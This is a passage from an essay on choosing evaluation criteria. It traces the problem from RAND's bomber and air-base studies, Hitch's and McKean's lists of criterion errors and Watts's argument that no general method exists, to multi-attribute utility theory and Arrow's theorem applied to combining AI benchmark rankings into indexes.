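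Ratios mislead only under some conditions. McKean's example depends on the old system being hard to expand. If the country could buy 20 copies of it, it could destroy the same 200 targets for $20 billion. A ratio also does no harm when its denominator is fixed, because the most damage per dollar is then the most damage. That was true of R-173's first ratio, so the problem there was the size of the budget. The two ratios based on losses did not have fixed denominators, so a small raid on a poorly defended target can score higher on damage per aircrew lost than a far more destructive raid.

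Analysts can also err by choosing a measure carelessly. Hitch complained in 1953 that they usually "solved" the criterion problem by taking the first plausible measure that came to mind. McKean illustrated the danger with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who was closing in on a speeding driver when the driver suddenly accelerated away. The policeman saw the gap widen, concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong. He had been judging his own motion by his speed relative to the car, which had worked well enough until the car's speed changed.

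McKean's 1964 list contains seven errors besides the neglect of scale. Most of the examples below adapt his delivery problem or the bomber studies.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting the wrong objective, or the wrong amount of it | Requiring delivery in 48 hours when customers care more about parts arriving undamaged |
| Ignoring uncertainty | Choosing a bomber as if the budget could not change |
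| Ignoring effects on other operations | Leaving out that a firm with its own trucks has more choice of where to build plants |
| Using the wrong concept of cost | Charging idle trucks at their original price instead of their present value in other uses |
| Ignoring time | Treating a profit in five years as equal to a profit today |
| Using an "overdetermined" test | Asking for the most damage at the least cost, when the cheapest option is to do nothing |
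| Applying a good criterion to the wrong problem | Finding the cheapest sites for overseas bases that an enemy could easily destroy |

### Hitch's reply to Koopman

In May 1956 the mathematician Bernard Koopman spoke to the Operations Research Society of America about fallacies in the field. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, agreed with him and asked why analysts made so many of these mistakes when choosing criteria. His immediate answer was that they had no body of theory to guide them. That was understandable in a new field, but he was disturbed that most of his colleagues didn't seem interested in developing one.

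He suspected they avoided the subject because it involves value judgements, which they considered unscientific. The field's journals, he said, mostly published articles on mathematical techniques and case studies whose authors mentioned their criteria only in passing. Yet in his experience the results depended far more on the criterion than on the mathematical model, which analysts studied and debated at length.

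Hitch described several ways analysts avoided choosing a criterion. Some let the customer choose it, a habit he called "authorititis". He thought this let the customer define the problem, which no self-respecting scientist would allow on a familiar subject. Others suffered from "mechanitis", using machines as a substitute for thinking. They listed every measure of benefit and effort they could think of, combined these in various ways, and had a computer find the best option for each combination.

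This left them with many conflicting answers. Some analysts recommended whichever option won on the most criteria, which Hitch called the fallacy of "misplaced democracy" because it treats all criteria as equal. The result also depends on which measures the analyst includes. In R-173, for example, the lighter turboprop won on two of the three ratios, but those two were hardly independent, since one used dollars, the other used pounds of aircraft, and heavier aircraft generally cost more. Other analysts gave all the answers to the customer, who knew even less than they did about what the criteria implied and ended up more confused than before.

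McKean was more willing to leave a choice to the client. He agreed that analysts should normally select the working criterion themselves. But where neither they nor the client could define a single objective, he thought analysts might describe the gains and costs of each option and let the client decide, as consumer magazines do for people buying television sets. Hitch thought analysts could often do better than that. The two positions are partly compatible, because a client can use a list of each option's consequences much more easily than a list of which option wins under each of twenty unexplained criteria.

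Hitch used one of Koopman's examples, the arrangement of warships against submarines, to show how analysts could do better. A formation can hunt submarines or protect other ships, and commanders usually want some of each. Hitch said that analysts shouldn't find the best formation for attack and the best for defence, then somehow combine the two. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that formation A gets 10 for attack and 2 for defence, while B gets 2 and 10. Splitting the ships between A and B might give about 6 on each. A formation C that scores 8 on both would be better, but an analyst who looked only for the best at each task would miss it. Hitch recommended converting both benefits to a common measure or, if that wasn't possible, searching for an option that does nearly as well as any other on both. The analyst might invent a new formation during that search.

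Hitch then examined a measure for the defensive part, the probability of preventing enemy submarines from getting through the screen of warships. A navy could do very well on this measure by keeping all its ships in harbour. If the analyst rules that out, the best answer seems to be an extremely dense screen. But dense screens use up warships, so the navy can form only a few, and too little shipping may cross the Atlantic. The analyst could add another constraint to prevent this. Hitch concluded that a low-level criterion must be consistent with the higher aim, which was to move shipping across the ocean. He also warned against criteria that need repeated constraints to keep them from giving absurd results.

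His warning shouldn't rule out all constraints, since nearly every practical decision has at least a budget constraint. The insurance company's single limit on harmful errors was reasonable. The harbour example is more worrying because each new constraint restores part of an objective that the measure should have reflected from the start.

Koopman had blamed some of the worst fallacies on the use of money as a measure of effort. Hitch guessed that analysts made even more mistakes by using man-hours, tons of steel or hours of waiting instead of money. Money is at least an adequate common measure of many economic resources, though he agreed it was irrelevant to Koopman's own examples. He ended by urging his colleagues to develop a theory of criteria, even if their first attempts were bad, and to stop choosing criteria casually in the meantime.

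### Wohlstetter's study of air bases

By then RAND had produced a study whose criterion its analysts admired. The study began in 1951, when the Air Force asked for advice on where to put its overseas bomber bases. Congress had authorized $3.5 billion for air bases that fiscal year, including $1.5 billion for bomber bases overseas. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, nearly turned the job down because it looked tedious, but he changed his mind when he realized that Soviet attacks would increasingly threaten such bases. The important question was how to base and operate the whole force, and finding the cheapest building sites was only a small part of it.

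*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four basing systems for the bombers the Air Force planned to have between 1956 and 1961. In wartime, the bombers could operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refuelling in the air, or from the United States with refuelling during short stops at overseas bases.

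The team examined four distances: from the bases to the targets, to the best entry points through Soviet defences, to their sources of supply, and to the places from which the Soviets could attack them. Improving one of these distances can worsen another. A base near the targets saves fuel, but it is usually near the enemy's bombers. Refuelling in the air lets the bombers be based far from danger but is very expensive. The B-47 could reach targets about 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling. According to Watts, extending this to 3,600 miles by air refuelling tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten.

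Accounts differ on the study's criterion. Wohlstetter and his colleagues say they aimed to maximize striking power in a war in which the Soviets also attack the bombers. Watts says the test was whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, and cites the RAND economist Andrew Marshall, who remembered survival as the main criterion. These descriptions are close, because a bomber destroyed on the ground has no striking power. But survival can't have been the whole test, as a hypothetical comparison at equal cost shows.

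| Invented figures, equal cost | Bombers bought | Share surviving attack | Bombers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas operating bases | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| US bases, refuelling stops overseas | 800 | 80% | 640 |

A planner who counted only the bombers bought would choose overseas bases, and one who looked only at the survival rate would choose air refuelling, but the third system leaves the most bombers able to strike back. Wohlstetter and colleagues found the same pattern in the real study. They expected the Air Force's earlier plan to leave most of the force seriously damaged on the ground. Relying on air refuelling would make the bases less vulnerable but would cost so much that total striking power would fall drastically. They preferred US bases with refuelling stops overseas, where the bombers would spend little time on the ground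 within easy reach of attack.

This criterion was better than R-173's because it considered what the enemy might do and served the higher aim of deterring a Soviet attack. A Soviet leader deciding whether to strike first would care how many American bombers could retaliate. The team also tested the systems against many possible conflicts and looked for a system that would work reasonably well in all of them, whereas Paxson's team had sought the best aircraft for one strike. This work did not require a vast set of computations.

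The Air Force adopted the main recommendation, and the RAND analyst Edward Quade credited the study with saving a billion dollars in planned construction. Much of the praise comes from RAND colleagues, though, and Watts had worked for Marshall. The study's effect may also be overstated, since Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force was already moving toward the system they preferred. No war tested the bases, so the case for the criterion rests mostly on the reasoning behind it.

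Wohlstetter's team found the four distances only as it studied how the bombers would operate. Marshall later said that Wohlstetter's "crucial invention" was staying open to the possibility that an analyst's first ideas about the criterion were wrong.

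## Why no general method has been found

Wohlstetter's team worked for about two years on a single basing problem, and the criterion it arrived at was of little use for any other problem. In 1956 Hitch thought the youth of operations research was enough to explain why it had no theory of criteria. Six decades later Watts still knew of no general method for choosing a criterion and suspected that none exists.

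People who call the criterion problem insoluble may mean that no single criterion suits every case, that no procedure yields the right criterion for each case, or that nobody can say anything useful about choosing. These claims need different evidence, and someone can hold one without the others. Hitch and McKean wrote in 1960 that there is clearly no "all-purpose criterion", but they were answering the question of what constructive advice they could give.

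### The argument from differing cases

Watts builds his argument in four steps:

1. Anyone who makes a strategic choice or explains a historical outcome relies on some criterion, stated or not.
2. The criteria that matter in different cases have little in common.
3. Which criterion is appropriate depends on the details of the case, including the aims, the costs, the available data, the politics around the analysis, the uncertainties and the time available.
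4. Nobody has found a formula that leads from such details to an appropriate criterion.

He concludes that there is probably no universal method, and that the choice will always depend partly on subjective judgement.

His evidence that criteria differ is a series of cases. For the U-boat war in the Atlantic, he looks at merchant ships sunk per U-boat lost. For the Allied bombing of Germany, one test is whether the Allies won control of the daytime sky before the Normandy landings. R-173, the bomber study, used damage per dollar and per aircrew. These measures share no common scale. Later cases include the rise of the West after 1500 and the use of gross domestic product to compare economies.

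Even a single case can need different criteria for different questions. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran from 1973, scored the ground forces in Central Europe by a weighted count of their weapons. By this measure, the Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO grew from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. Marshall and James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, also wanted to know what share of the Soviet economy went to the military. The CIA estimated 6 or 7%, about the same as the American share. But the Soviet economy was thought to be half the size of the American one, and the Soviets were spending more in total on their forces, so the two men reasoned that the share had to be at least 12%, which would be a heavy burden. The count of weapons matters more to someone worried about an attack next year, while the economic burden matters more to someone planning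 for decades of competition.

Watts calls his thesis a conjecture and concedes that it may be impossible to prove in anything like a mathematical sense. He also admits that he did not choose his cases at random, so he could have picked ones that suited him. He replies that he only needs some cases with very different criteria. This is a sound defence of the claim that no single criterion suits every case, because two such cases are enough to support it, however he chose them.

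A criterion can fit every case only if it is too vague to use by itself. RAND's economists proposed the greatest excess of value over cost as an ideal. It applies to convoys, bombers and insurance software alike, but it can't rank anything until someone decides what counts as value and how much each thing is worth. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, an outline from 1958, calls such objectives "broad but empty" and contrasts them with the opposite error of maximizing one specific performance figure.

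### What differing criteria leave open

Different answers in different cases do not rule out a common procedure. The quadratic formula solves both x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and x² − 9x + 20 = 0, although the solutions are 2 and 3 for the first equation and 4 and 5 for the second. An analyst might have a procedure that starts from the aims, costs and uncertainties of a case and selects the share of ships lost as the measure for convoys and surviving striking power as the measure for air bases. The measures it selected would vary as widely as the criteria that Watts collected.

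The fourth step is that nobody has found such a procedure. How much this proves depends on how hard people have looked. Hitch complained that most of his colleagues weren't looking at all, and governments may not have wanted them to. *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (Schlesinger, 1967) describes how officials ignored a 1956 American law that required five-year cost estimates for new programmes. Politicians gain support by promising something to many groups at once, and an explicit criterion would reveal which group comes last. But decision theorists have worked seriously on the problem since the 1950s, so the lack of a procedure is at least some evidence.

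Watts notes that some problems are impossible, such as trisecting any given angle with only a straightedge and compass. Mathematicians could prove this because the rules specify exactly which lines and circles a person may draw. Nobody has specified what information a method for choosing criteria may use, or what would make its answer correct, so there is no precise claim of impossibility to prove.

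He also draws on the limits of historical knowledge, guessing that historians may have as little as 5% of the information they would need to fully explain the West's rise. This is a good reason to distrust confident explanations of the past, but it has little bearing on choices. Explaining why the Allies won the Battle of the Atlantic means finding causes, whereas someone choosing between two bombers wants to know which is better, and could be unsure of that even with a perfect record of every earlier war.

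### Checking a criterion against the objective

A stronger argument is that testing a criterion requires the knowledge the criterion is supposed to provide. Let u(x) be how well option x achieves the real objective, and c(x) its score on the criterion. The criterion is reliable if a higher score always means a better option, so that c(x) > c(y) only when u(x) > u(y). Checking this requires knowing how the options rank by u, and an analyst who knew that could choose by u directly and would hardly need c.

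*Guidance for Decision* (Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues, 1981), a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, gives an example from road safety. A city that measures safety by deaths prevented will give priority to places where cars collide at high speed, while one that measures it by the economic cost of accidents may give priority to rush-hour traffic, where slow collisions are very common. Both measures are proxies for safety, and nobody can tell which is closer to it without first saying what safety is worth and to whom.

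The difficulty is much smaller when people can observe the objective afterwards, as the wartime analysts could. The insurance company can check whether models that did well on its test made fewer costly mistakes in use. If they did, it has some reason to trust the test for the next model.

The planners of a bomber force meant to deter war had no such check. Each year of peace could be explained by an excellent force, by Soviet leaders having no plan to attack, or by both. Watts notes that interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War suggested American observers had often exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. Even decades of peace therefore did not show how well the force had deterred anyone. A developer deciding whether to release a frontier model is partly in each position. Its customers will soon report everyday mistakes, but years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence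 of how likely one had been.

### The regress of criteria

An analyst who can't observe the objective can still compare a criterion with a broader one. Schwarz and colleagues borrow an example of sub-optimization from RAND's Edward Quade. An amusement park that wants to make the most money from parking may build a small car park, which saves on land and attendants. But the whole business might earn more if it provided a space for everyone, perhaps free, because visitors who can't park will go elsewhere.

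The income of the whole business is a criterion too, and it may be the wrong one if the owners also care about jobs in the town. Checking a criterion requires another criterion, which needs its own check.

In a 1948 RAND paper that Watts quotes, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan argued that nobody could define military worth without considering the whole social process around a military action, and all of its objectives. An analyst who tried to do this would never finish. At the top of the chain is the social utility function, which RAND's economists said nobody possessed.

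A commander or minister could end the regress by decree, but in 1960 Hitch warned analysts against "false hopes for authoritarian or external solutions". A senior official's objective is not necessarily a good one, and the official may have chosen it as casually as any analyst would.

Checking is still useful, even though the regress means that no check is final. Hitch had to move up only one level, from the screen of warships to the shipping it protected, to find the flaw in the measure he was examining. Analysts can also stop at a level where everyone concerned agrees on the objective, as the Allies agreed that they wanted ships to arrive. But no procedure can show that a criterion is right without relying somewhere on an objective that people simply accept.

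### Value judgements

People often disagree about the objective. Schlesinger observed that a public programme may have many objectives with no common measure, and that an analyst can put a dollar value on them only by making rather arbitrary judgements. Costs are usually easier to state in dollars. He thought a cost-benefit study therefore tends to become a crude comparison of costs, which favours the cheapest option.

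Schlesinger expected measures of merit for "higher-order problems" to improve somewhat, but wrote that their "irreducibly subjective element" would remain substantial. Watts relies heavily on this remark, but it is an experienced analyst's opinion from a footnote that gives little argument for it. Schlesinger said there that he could not discuss the criterion problem at length. A companion paper, *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies* (1967), adds that large studies inevitably contain unstated assumptions about matters outside their technical scope.

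Cost-benefit analysis is a good test of his view because it comes close to being a general procedure. The analyst lists every consequence of each option, estimates its probability, converts it to money, applies a discount rate to later consequences, and adds everything up. Schwarz and colleagues say that, in theory, a government could use this to compare an irrigation scheme with a programme to reduce infant deaths.

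The discount rate alone can decide the result. Suppose a dam costs $20 million now and brings a single benefit of $100 million in 50 years. That benefit is worth about $37 million today at a discount rate of 2%, which is more than the dam costs, but only about $3.4 million at 7%, which is far less. Schwarz and colleagues report that advocates of water projects had used rates as low as 2% where the benefits were marginal and distant.

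Adding up costs and benefits also hides who gains and who loses. A new airport's benefits to travellers may exceed its total costs, even though households under the flight path lose their quiet and would not consider any likely payment adequate. Schwarz and colleagues think the analyst should report such a loss separately, because the responsible public body should decide whether it is acceptable.

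Better engineering studies could settle some factual disagreements about the dam, such as how long it will last. But two officials can agree on every fact and still disagree about how to weigh water for their grandchildren against this year's taxes. Schwarz and colleagues argue that there is no single optimal choice when there are several decision-makers, because what is optimal depends on a particular person's values and needs.

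### Multi-attribute utility theory

Disagreement between people doesn't prevent one person from having a general method. The best candidate is multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. It builds a criterion from a decision-maker's answers to structured questions. RAND's analysts had already connected utility theory with choosing a criterion. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968) includes a section on utilities subtitled "The Theory of Criterion Selection".

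The simplest version is a weighted sum:

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are an option's results on n measures. Each function v converts a result to a scale from 0 (the worst result under consideration) to 1 (the best). The weights w add up to 1. The rule is to choose the option with the highest V.

This form is valid only if the decision-maker's preferences meet certain conditions. When there are three or more measures and the outcome of each option is known, the main condition is that the trade-off between any two measures does not depend on the levels of the others. For example, if a manager would accept two more harmful errors per 1,000 tasks in return for five points of accuracy when a task costs 20 cents, she would also have to accept that exchange when a task costs 30 cents.

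Models A and B from the invented insurance example illustrate how an analyst obtains the weights. A is 90% accurate and B is 84% accurate, but A makes five harmful errors per 1,000 tasks while B makes one, and A costs 30 cents per task while B costs 20. The analyst scores accuracy from 0 at 80% to 1 at 90%, assuming that each percentage point in that range is worth the same. On both harmful errors and cost, A scores 0 and B scores 1.

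The analyst asks the manager to compare two hypothetical models that cost the same. The first has 80% accuracy and makes one harmful error per 1,000 tasks, while the second makes five. The manager says she would like them equally if the second had 88% accuracy. Reducing errors from five to one is therefore worth eight of the ten points of accuracy, so the weight on errors is 0.8 times the weight on accuracy. The analyst then asks what accuracy would make up for paying 30 cents instead of 20. She says 82%, so the weight on cost is 0.2 times the weight on accuracy. Since the weights add up to 1, they are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.4 for errors and 0.1 for cost.

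| Invented answers | Office that pays out automatically | Office where a clerk checks payments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that makes up for the extra errors | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy that makes up for the extra cost | 82% | 82% |
| Weights on accuracy, errors and cost | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Value of A | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Value of B | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The manager in the first column should buy B, and the one in the second should buy A. If both give 82% for cost, the choice changes when the answer about errors passes 84%.

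The independence condition can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose the company adds a fourth measure, the share of payments that a clerk checks. A manager may accept only a small loss of accuracy to avoid harmful errors if the clerk checks every payment, but a much larger loss if the clerk checks none. Her trade-off between accuracy and harmful errors then depends on the fourth measure, so no weighted sum can represent her preferences.

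For choices under risk, a weighted sum needs a stricter condition, called additive independence. Suppose a manager must choose between two gambles on a model's accuracy and errors. The first gives a 50% chance of the best result on both measures and a 50% chance of the worst on both. The second gives a 50% chance of the best accuracy with the worst errors, and a 50% chance of the reverse. Each measure, taken separately, has the same chances in both gambles, so a weighted sum values the gambles equally. A manager who especially wants to avoid a model that is bad in both ways would prefer the second. The theory can often represent her preference by adding a term that multiplies the two scores together, but the analyst then has to ask more questions.

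Measurement theory is the study of when numbers correctly represent properties such as length. It includes the conditions under which someone's preferences among combinations of things fit a sum of separate scores, and the weighted sum above depends on those conditions. Watts looked to the theory for help but decided that it had little bearing on criteria, because he thought the worth of an outcome isn't a quantity like length. He dismissed it too quickly, although it can't determine what anyone should prefer.

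Multi-attribute utility theory has the same limit. The two managers followed the procedure correctly and used the same test results, but reached opposite conclusions because they put in different judgements. Someone also had to decide which measures to include and whose judgements to use. If several people give judgements, each person's judgements act as a separate criterion, and Arrow's theorem restricts how the resulting rankings can be merged.

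The procedure is still useful. If the first manager gives these answers and then insists on buying A, she has either answered a question badly or left out something she cares about, and she can look for the mistake. Schwarz and colleagues call this form of analysis far better than older indices, such as one for aircraft that multiplied speed, reliability and payload and divided by cost and fuel. They also warn that answering the questions can take substantial effort, and that a valid function may be impossible to build in many situations. A manager who has never considered what a harmful error is worth may make up a figure on the spot.

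The claim that no procedure yields the right criterion is well supported for procedures that use only the facts of a case, since two people can agree on the facts and reasonably want different things. But it is too strong if it includes procedures in which decision-makers are also asked what they value. Such procedures exist, and their results are about as good as the answers decision-makers give.

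### Leaving out the single criterion

Schwarz and colleagues recommend avoiding the criterion problem by using a scorecard, a table that the analyst Bruce Goeller had promoted, with a column for each option and a row for each consequence. The entries stay in natural units such as dollars, households or tons. Goeller coloured the best entry in each row green and the worst red, with blue and orange in between. The decision-makers apply their own weights, so they can agree on a decision without agreeing on values.

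A team led by the ecologist C. S. Holling used this approach to study forests in New Brunswick infested with budworm, an insect. They compared simulated ways of managing the forest on five main indicators: wood volume, harvesting cost, unemployment, recreation quality and insecticide use. New rules for spraying and harvesting improved wood volume and recreation compared with the historical policy, but made unemployment and spraying somewhat worse. The team then tried cutting down threatened trees, which reduced spraying but made employment even more irregular. Finally, they added a hypothetical virus that attacks budworms. Spraying fell substantially, unemployment did not rise drastically, and the forest held more wood than under any other policy.

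With a single score, the team might have picked the best of the early policies and stopped. Because they could see what was wrong with each one, they knew what to look for next. The virus was simulated, though, so the example is better evidence for their search method than for the policy they found.

A scorecard doesn't avoid the criterion problem entirely, because the analyst still chooses the rows and the units. Studies had usually reported aircraft and traffic noise as the area of land above some noise level, but Goeller preferred to count the people it annoyed, which can favour a different route. A reader who counts the green cells treats every row as equally important, which is Hitch's fallacy of misplaced democracy. Someone also still has to choose once the table is complete. Schwarz and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the person responsible for the decision has to face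 the trade-offs.

### Recognizing a bad criterion

The claim that nobody can say anything useful about choosing measures is the easiest to reject. Hitch said in 1956 that analysts didn't know how to choose the best criterion, but in many cases knew enough "to distinguish the good from the very bad". They lacked a complete theory but had a good deal of relevant theory, for example about when money is a suitable measure of effort.

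This is possible because rejecting a criterion takes much less knowledge than proving one right. An analyst can reject criterion c with a single pair of options, if c puts x above y and everyone can see that y is better, but proving c reliable requires knowing how all the options rank by the real objective. Nobody needs a theory of naval value to know that a fleet that never leaves harbour is not protecting trade. Similarly, each entry in the list of criterion errors that RAND's economists compiled describes how a plausible measure can favour an option that its own user would not want.

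Such tests work only if an analyst thinks of a pair of options that reveals the flaw, and people who are attached to a measure may not look hard for one. Paxson's team saw nothing absurd in a bomber designed for one strike on a small budget. A criterion can also pass every obvious test and still mislead in a close decision, where nobody is sure which option is better.

Several criteria may also remain after an analyst rules out the poor ones. In the road-safety example, an analyst could easily persuade a city not to judge its safety programme by the number of speeding fines, because the police could double the fines without preventing any crashes. That argument doesn't help the city choose between preventing deaths and reducing the total cost of accidents. If the city wants to count both, it has to decide how much weight to give each.

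## Combining several measures into one number

The city could settle its question with a composite index. For example, it could give deaths 70% of the weight and the total cost of accidents 30%, then rank every road scheme by the weighted sum. Anyone building such an index has to put measures with different units on a common scale, give each a weight, and choose a rule for combining them. Any of these decisions can change which option ranks first.

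### Scale, weights and the rule of combination

Computer engineers faced the problem of scale when they summarized a machine's performance on several programs. A common method was to divide each result by a reference machine's result and average the ratios. In 1986 Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned that the ranking can then depend on which machine is the reference. Suppose machine X scores 10 on one program and 40 on another, while machine Y scores 20 on both, and higher is better.

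| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y's scores divided by X's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| X's scores divided by Y's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Whichever machine, X or Y, is the reference, the other looks 25% better. This happens because an average of ratios gives the most credit for beating the reference where the reference is weak.

Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. It is 20 for both machines, and they tie regardless of which one is the reference. But the geometric mean still isn't right for every user. Suppose the same numbers are running times in seconds, so lower is better. Someone who runs each program once a day waits 50 seconds with X and 40 with Y. Someone who runs the first program three times a day and the second once waits 70 seconds with X and 80 with Y. The weights here depend on how people use the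 machines, so they can't come from an averaging formula.

The way a measure is scaled also affects how much it counts in the combined number, and the stated weights don't show this effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a 0-to-100 Intelligence Index. One component, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result 15% of the weight. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same gain worth 1.5 points, as doubling the weight would.

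The way measures are combined determines whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. A weighted average always allows this, though multi-attribute utility theory shows that such an average fits a person's preferences only under certain conditions. An evaluator who doesn't want to allow it can use a gate. On AutomationBench-AA, another component of the index, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule, however much of the work it finishes. But this component has only 5% of the weight in the index, so a model that broke a rule in every task would lose at most five points and could make them up with higher coding scores.

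### Rankings as votes

An evaluator can avoid scales altogether by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. The benchmarks then act as voters and the models as candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to AI evaluation. If there are at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

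- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C (social ordering).
- If A beats B on every benchmark, A ranks above B overall (weak Pareto).
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how they compare on each benchmark, and not on any third model (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
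- No single benchmark always decides the overall order (non-dictatorship).

Majority voting fails to produce a consistent ranking in the following case.

| Benchmark (invented results) | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Mathematics | B | C | A |
| Writing | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on coding and writing, B beats model C on coding and mathematics, and C beats A on mathematics and writing. Whichever model an evaluator ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three benchmarks.

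Other rules break other conditions. Ranking systems by the coding benchmark alone makes that benchmark a dictator. Declaring a tie unless all benchmarks agree can produce inconsistent ties. For example, if the order is A, B, C on coding and C, A, B on mathematics, C ties with both A and B, although A beats B on both benchmarks.

Averaging each model's ranks always gives a consistent ranking, but a third model can change the order of the other two. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example for the closely related win rate, which measures how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. On four tasks the order is A, B, C, on three it is B, C, A, and on two it is C, A, B. A and B tie for first with ten wins each. Adding a model D that finishes immediately behind B on all nine tasks gives B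 nine more wins but A only six, so B now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, which doesn't affect the result.)

Gordienko and colleagues found both problems in real results. They used HELM MMLU, a collection of test results on exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of these three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They tried different sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

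Gordienko and colleagues also added Llama-2 to a comparison of 15 models on world history, where it was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects. Since they were looking for reversals, the counts show that these are easy to find, but not how often they affect a published ranking.

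### Comparable scores

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. An evaluator who averages scores on fixed scales can meet the other conditions, because adding a model D does not change the averages of A and B. But averaging assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another. The invented scores below produce the same cycle.

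| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 55 | 64 | 60 |
| Writing | 70 | 69 | 72 |
| Average | 71.7 | 64.3 | 60.7 |
| Coding, harder tasks | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Average with harder coding tasks | 45.0 | 46.3 | 45.7 |

A comes first because of its 30-point lead in coding. If the evaluator replaces the coding tasks with harder ones, that lead shrinks to four points and A drops to last place overall, even though the models and their order on each benchmark haven't changed.

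Zhang and Hardt make a similar objection to averages. Even when two tasks have similar scales, one may be easier to improve on, and the average then rewards progress on that task more. Combining measures is safer when each one converts to something the user wants. The insurance company could turn accuracy, cost and harmful errors into dollars per claim, although it still had to judge what a harmful error cost. Coding and writing scores have no such common unit until someone decides what the work is for.

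### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Evaluators often add more kinds of tasks to make an index more representative. Zhang and Hardt argue that this also makes the ranking less stable. They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

W = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks over all tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three tasks all rank three models in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 0. In the coding, mathematics and writing cycle, every model's total is 6, so S is 0 and W is 1.

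One study measured sensitivity by how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, the change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If half the answers on a four-option test are random, each model's expected score moves halfway toward 25%. The models stay in the same order, but every gap between them halves, as if the evaluator had halved the task's weight. For benchmarks that combine rankings, the change was to add weaker models to a set that began with only the top fifth.

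Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Across them, benchmarks with more diversity, meaning that model rankings differed more from task to task, were also more sensitive to changes. This makes sense because changing the tasks' weights can reverse the order of two models only if that order differs between tasks. No benchmark had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two extremes: a single task repeated many times, which is perfectly stable, and tasks with random rankings. But they measured how far a ranking could move under the most disruptive changes they could find, so their results don't show how much rankings move in ordinary use.

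Gordienko and colleagues reply that real metrics rarely produce every possible combination of rankings, so Arrow's universal domain condition is too strong. One pattern they study is "single-peaked" rankings, where the models can be lined up so that each metric has one best point and gets steadily worse on either side of it. For example, take a small, a medium and a large model, in that order. The small model might be the fastest and the large one the slowest, with the order reversed for accuracy, while the medium model might be best on accuracy per dollar. Majority voting can't produce a cycle in such cases, even though speed and accuracy disagree completely, so the risk of a cycle depends on the pattern of disagreement as well as the amount.

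In HELM MMLU, the pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or about 41%. An evaluator would therefore have to check for it, and check again whenever a new model was added. Majority voting also counts every metric equally, so two measures of speed can outvote one of accuracy.

### Weighted unit values in Central Europe

The US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency began building a composite index in 1972 to compare the ground forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and published a third version in 1979. Watts describes how the agency computed a "weighted unit value" for a division.

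The analysts sorted weapons into nine categories, from tanks to small arms, chose a reference weapon in each, and scored the others against it. An armoured personnel carrier's score, for example, was 0.3F + 0.3M + 0.15S + 0.25T, where F stands for firepower, M for mobility, S for survivability and T for the number of troops it carries. F came from further formulas, and M had 11 terms in the first version. Where the analysts could not measure a characteristic, they asked panels of military experts to agree on an estimate.

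To score a division, they multiplied the number of each weapon by its score, then by a weight for its category, and added up the results. Panels of experts also chose the category weights, with separate sets for attack and defence. Watts reproduces a calculation for a hypothetical American division of the late 1970s.

| Category | Weapons | Sum of weapon scores | Category weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
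| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 699 | 350 | 73 | 25,573 |
| Small arms | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,089 |
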